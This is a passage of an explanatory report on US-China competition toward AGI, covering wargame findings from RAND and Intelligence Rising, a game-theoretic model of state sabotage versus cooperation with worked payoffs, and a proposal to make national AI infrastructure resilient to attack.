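Predd and colleagues report that participants who expected a first-mover advantage from reaching AGI recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously participants considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up part of a lead in return for an understanding with China.

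Belief in a first-mover advantage may lead participants to favor confrontation, but those who already favor confrontation might also find claims about such an advantage more convincing. Researchers could separate these effects by giving randomly chosen groups different estimates of how long the advantage would last and comparing their advice. Because the participants were advising an American president, their decisions are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond.

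Another game, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams representing governments and other important actors in the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. This is the fear behind the commitment problem, but players may be more willing to attack than real governments because nobody dies in a simulated war.

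Rich Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises can reveal that a committee lacks the information it needs, or that one untested belief is shaping all its advice. A real president would have different intelligence, more or less time, and voters and allies to worry about, so how often players attack in a game isn't an estimate of how likely a real attack is.

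### Sabotage or resilience

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the United States and China. He starts from assumptions about what each state wants and works out which choice serves it best. In the first version of his model, both economies grow most if the two states cooperate, but each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does.

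In an example with invented payoffs, each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state therefore does better by sabotaging, whatever its rival does, so both sabotage and get 2. Root finds that adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that people fail to control, can create conditions for cooperation.

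These results depend heavily on how much sabotage achieves. If the rival had spread its AI workers over hundreds of data centers, sabotaging it while it cooperated might be worth only 2.5 instead of 4. A state that expected cooperation would then do better to cooperate too. Each state would still choose sabotage if it expected sabotage from the other, so the result would depend on whether each trusted the other to cooperate.

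Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making an attack less useful. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled forces, rather than focus on winning the AI race or slowing it down. For AI workers, this would mean keeping spare capacity, copying important data to several sites and protecting power and cooling. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) also calls uninterrupted computing a national security priority.

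The Rideout proposal suits a gradual shift better than sabotage does, because it doesn't require the government to decide exactly when a rival's workforce has become intolerable. Mueller points out that most resilience measures give a rival little reason to feel threatened. They are expensive, though. A company would have to pay for backup generators and spare chips every year, even if nobody attacked it, and Mueller expects private companies to resist the loss of efficiency unless they believe the danger is real.
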